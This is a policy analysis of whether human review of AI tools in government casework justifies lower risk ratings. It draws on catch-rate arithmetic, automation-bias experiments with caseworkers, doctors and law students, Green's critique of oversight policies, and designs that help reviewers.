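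These differences remain even when the forms cover the same topics. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) compares frameworks from several countries, including Canada. Of the 11 frameworks that stated principles, 10 covered fairness, reliability and safety, and transparency. All 10 frameworks that identified who should take part relied on information from the development team. For the benefit tool, that team could describe the model and the data, but the caseworkers would know better whether two claims a day left them enough time to read the files.

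Australian agencies may use their own assessment process instead of DTA's tool if it produces the same or a higher risk rating. To check that, an agency would need to rate the same uses with both. It would also need to know how much two officers' ratings of the same use differ when they use DTA's tool, which DTA did not measure in its pilot.

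## Does human review justify a lower risk rating?

The invented benefit tool would get different ratings under the five procedures, but the agency would probably argue under each that the tool only advises and that a caseworker checks its output and makes the decision, so its errors would not get past the caseworker. The Danish agencies used this argument to help lower their rating of the likelihood of harm from false answers to "unlikely". The Canadian payroll department pointed out that staff could override its assistant, and American agencies use officials' review to argue that a tool's output is not a principal basis for a decision.

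Human review justifies a lower risk rating if reviewers catch the errors, which depends partly on how much time they have. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues estimated in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) that attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who did not answer a lawsuit. In that time they have to check over a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

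Reviewers also have to see the source, not just the summary, and know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake. They have to be willing to overrule the tool, and their managers have to let them. A caseworker with plenty of time and the full file will still pass on an error if she assumes the tool is more likely than she is to get the rules right.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tool writes 10,000 summaries a year and 3% of them, or 300, contain a serious error. Reviewers who catch 90% of these errors would miss 30, and reviewers who catch half would miss 150. The table converts these figures into likelihood scores on the five-point scale for British departments.

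| | No review | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious errors left in a year | 300 | 30 | 150 |
| Chance that a given summary has one | 3% (score 1) | 0.3% (score 1) | 1.5% (score 1) |
| Chance that at least one of 20 summaries has one | 46% (score 3) | 6% (score 2) | 26% (score 3) |
| Chance of at least one in the year | Almost 100% (score 5) | Almost 100% (score 5) | Almost 100% (score 5) |

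Review makes no difference to the score if the team rates a single summary or a whole year of summaries, however good the reviewers are. If the team rates a batch of 20, only the better reviewers lower the score. A team could therefore get the score right without knowing whether its reviewers leave 30 or 150 errors uncorrected.

To find out, an agency would have to measure four things.

To measure the tool's error rate, someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the source documents before reviewers correct them. In the two-month hospital pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors did this for 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes (4.7%), looking for four types of error and rating each one's potential harm from 0 to 5. The sample should include complex cases, because an error rate from simple files would make the tool look more accurate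 than it is. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, language models could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to a family's goals, and did worse as cases became more complex.

An agency can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors or by rechecking summaries the reviewers have already passed. If 1,000 summaries contained about 30 serious errors before review, the recheck should find about 3 if reviewers catch 90% of them and about 15 if they catch half.

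**Harmful corrections.** Reviewers sometimes change a correct summary and make it wrong.

Whether the tool reduces serious errors depends on how often officials make them without it. If they make serious errors in 1% of cases, that is 100 a year, and the tool with the weaker reviewers would increase the number. If they make them in 2% of cases, the tool would reduce the number even with the weaker reviewers.

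The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. Danish authorities have to monitor it if they use Copilot for casework. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends tracking it, along with random audits to find officials who approve outputs faster than they could check them. But the override rate doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. If two teams each reviewed 10,000 summaries, 300 of them with errors, one team might catch 270 of the errors and change 30 sound summaries, while the other might catch 150 and change 150 sound ones. Both would have an override rate of 3%.

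### What reviewers catch in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine produces and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Another review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission by copying a wrong income from a summary when the payslip in the file shows the right one, and an error of omission by never asking about a second illness because the summary doesn't mention it.

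Biro and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring a catch rate. They showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* At that rate, 200 of the 300 errors in the example would remain. Only one doctor dealt with all four faulty drafts, yet 90% of the group considered the drafts trustworthy. Epocrates reported that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. The experiment included only four faulty drafts and did not show how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

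The review *For the record* cites more encouraging research, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both percentages are shares of notes, reviewers removed these errors from about 88% of the notes that had them. But garbled words are easier to notice than a language model's errors.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic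 reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

Both groups had the tool, so the trial shows the harm bad advice did to doctors' performance, but not how they would have done with no advice. It also did not include untrained doctors, who might have done worse. The trial is still a warning about relying on awareness alone, because bad advice harmed the performance of doctors who had been taught to be critical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them.

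Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a tool's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Later, when a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Agency staff could similarly come to trust a tool that does well on easy cases in a pilot, then miss its mistakes on harder ones.

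### Caseworkers and law students

The experiment closest to the benefit tool is about food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Without help they got 49% right. With suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%, they averaged 70%. The median time per question was about the same, at 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without.

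On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, of which there were only four, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%. Caseworkers would mostly have got these right if they had ignored the tool.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. With chatbots that were 96–100% accurate, the caseworkers got only 76% right, so they would have done much better by copying every chatbot answer. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and found almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate the caseworkers thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy. The caseworkers seem to have followed it about as often whether it was good or bad.

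These results probably understate what a good reviewer can do. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, so they could not check a suggestion against the rules. The participants also advise people on several programmes and do not decide claims. Another 37% failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers' real jobs are full of distractions too.

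Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had each review 12 debt cases with access to the source text, taking up to ten minutes per case. Half used an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that judged whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the relevant passage. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and were 26% faster.

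The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also followed some that unaided students had avoided. Of 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, assisted students rejected 9 and unaided students 8. Both groups missed three of the six defects in the plaintiff's proof that it owned the debt. These comparisons are rough because there were so few defects, but the evidence that overall accuracy improved is much stronger.

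Neither experiment varied the time allowed, so neither tested the effect of time pressure. Worledge and colleagues think a four-minute limit might hurt unaided reviewers more than assisted ones, which would make the assistant more valuable. But the limit could equally leave assisted reviewers no time to open the quotations.

### What happens in daily work

Field studies give more mixed results than the experiments. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from audit logs that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients they received. The system had drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to read. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports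 that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations concluded that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work. Low use shows that staff will disagree with a tool, but it doesn't show that they reject the right drafts.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers checked whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's material from those of doctors who did not, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the doctors also questioned and examined the patients, so they had their own source of facts, unlike a caseworker who knows the claimant only from the file.

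Use can also change over time, so an agency's measurements of its reviewers in the first month may not hold in the sixth. The food stamp chatbot had a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles as well, and its use tended to decline without continuing support from the organisation, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

### The case against oversight policies

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments should stop treating human review as a remedy. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance and the rules for two controversial kinds of risk assessment. Examples include the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-risk cases, and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of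 facial recognition.

Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that human oversight works, and that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what policies that require it expect of them. Green argues that these policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable, give agencies a "false sense of security", and let agencies and suppliers blame a junior official when a tool goes wrong.

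Green would allow both human judgement and algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. None of the approval records from the six countries in the earlier sections includes a measurement of the share of errors its reviewers catch, so none would clearly meet this standard.

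Green wrote before agencies adopted today's language models, and many of Green's examples are predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't check such a score against the file because the event hasn't happened yet. Review should work better for summaries, which officials can check against the source, provided they open it. The Los Angeles experiment supports this.

The main reply to Green is that officials without AI also make serious errors. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. In 4% the court should have refused, in 10% it should have awarded less, and in 32% the plaintiff should have corrected the paperwork first. The court also refused none of the 92 requests that they sampled before knowing the outcome, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. An agency that rejects an AI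 tool because human reviewers miss errors may therefore be keeping a process in which officials miss more of them.

A person checking an AI tool's output can also be more accurate than either the person or the tool alone. Assisted students were more accurate than unaided students on all seven legal requirements, and more accurate than the assistant alone on six. The margins over the assistant were only one to three percentage points, and the researchers did not find them statistically significant. Green asks for this kind of evidence before adoption, although court attorneys would be better subjects than students.

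Another objection is that review can make a good tool's results worse. An essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people, it also beats people working with AI. The food stamp results fit this, since caseworkers with near-perfect chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions an earlier trial that also fits, in which GPT-4 did well alone but did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning.

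If human review makes a tool less accurate, and so less safe, an agency should not lower the tool's risk rating because of it. But accuracy on test questions is a narrow measure. A caseworker can phone the claimant to ask about a missing document, and European law generally requires a person to be involved in decisions with significant effects.

### The British government on review in practice

*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), published by the UK's Government Communications, warns that people cannot act as a check on AI output unless they have enough time, expertise and authority to challenge it. The toolkit came from the team that built Assist, a generative tool for government communicators, and covers the ordinary ways in which well-meaning staff misuse such tools.

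The toolkit illustrates this with invented employees. Nithya, an analyst, has to write an urgent briefing on a policy she hardly knows. Without the time or knowledge to check an AI answer properly, she scans it for obvious errors and copies it in. Colleagues quote false information from it before anyone notices.

Sarah, a manager, uses a tool that scores job applications and gives a short reason for each score. Her organisation requires managers to check the scores, but training is optional. She finds the scores and reasons plausible and changes none of the scores. She assumes her employer would not provide the tool if it were unreliable. Her organisation could truthfully write in the tool's approval record that a manager reviews every score.

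These are thought experiments, so they are evidence of how officials expect review to fail, not of how often it fails. A list of typical obstacles includes the remark "I don't want to waste time checking the outputs".

In its toolkit, Government Communications asks teams, before they launch a tool, whether users know the subject well enough to judge the output and whether deadlines will stop them from checking it. Its suggestions include testing the tool against people on the same tasks, telling staff which tasks need the most checking, making it safe to raise concerns, and regularly comparing AI-assisted decisions with human-only ones. That last comparison would show how often officials make errors on their own, which is needed for the calculation. But the toolkit is only advice, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch to justify a lower risk rating.

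### Designs that improved checking

Some designs have helped reviewers in tests, although most of the evidence comes from simulated work.

- **Verified quotations.** The court assistant first picks out passages that bear on a requirement. Software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find, and the model writes its recommendation from the rest. Reviewers can open the page with the passage highlighted. This prevents invented quotations, but the model can still overlook a passage that matters.
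- **Warnings about specific answers.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a score and traffic light based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so either could have produced the gain. The other models may also find planted errors easier to spot than mistakes they would make themselves.
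- **Highlighting.** Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighted passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, an awkward result for agencies that have chosen summaries.
- **Checklists.** The unaided law students rejected more bad cases than the court had. They worked through an explicit list of requirements, which the court does not use as standard, but they also had more time.

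General warnings have less support. Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence for them in earlier research, and such warnings may also make people distrust correct answers. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing the reasons for an AI's answer doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. People also defer more to AI when its answers are harder to check, which may be why quotations work better than explanations.

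All these designs still require reviewers' time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, checking 10,000 summaries a year would take 750 hours. If an agency measures its catch rate when reviewers have 4.5 minutes per summary, but gives them one minute in daily work, it cannot use that catch rate to justify a lower risk rating.
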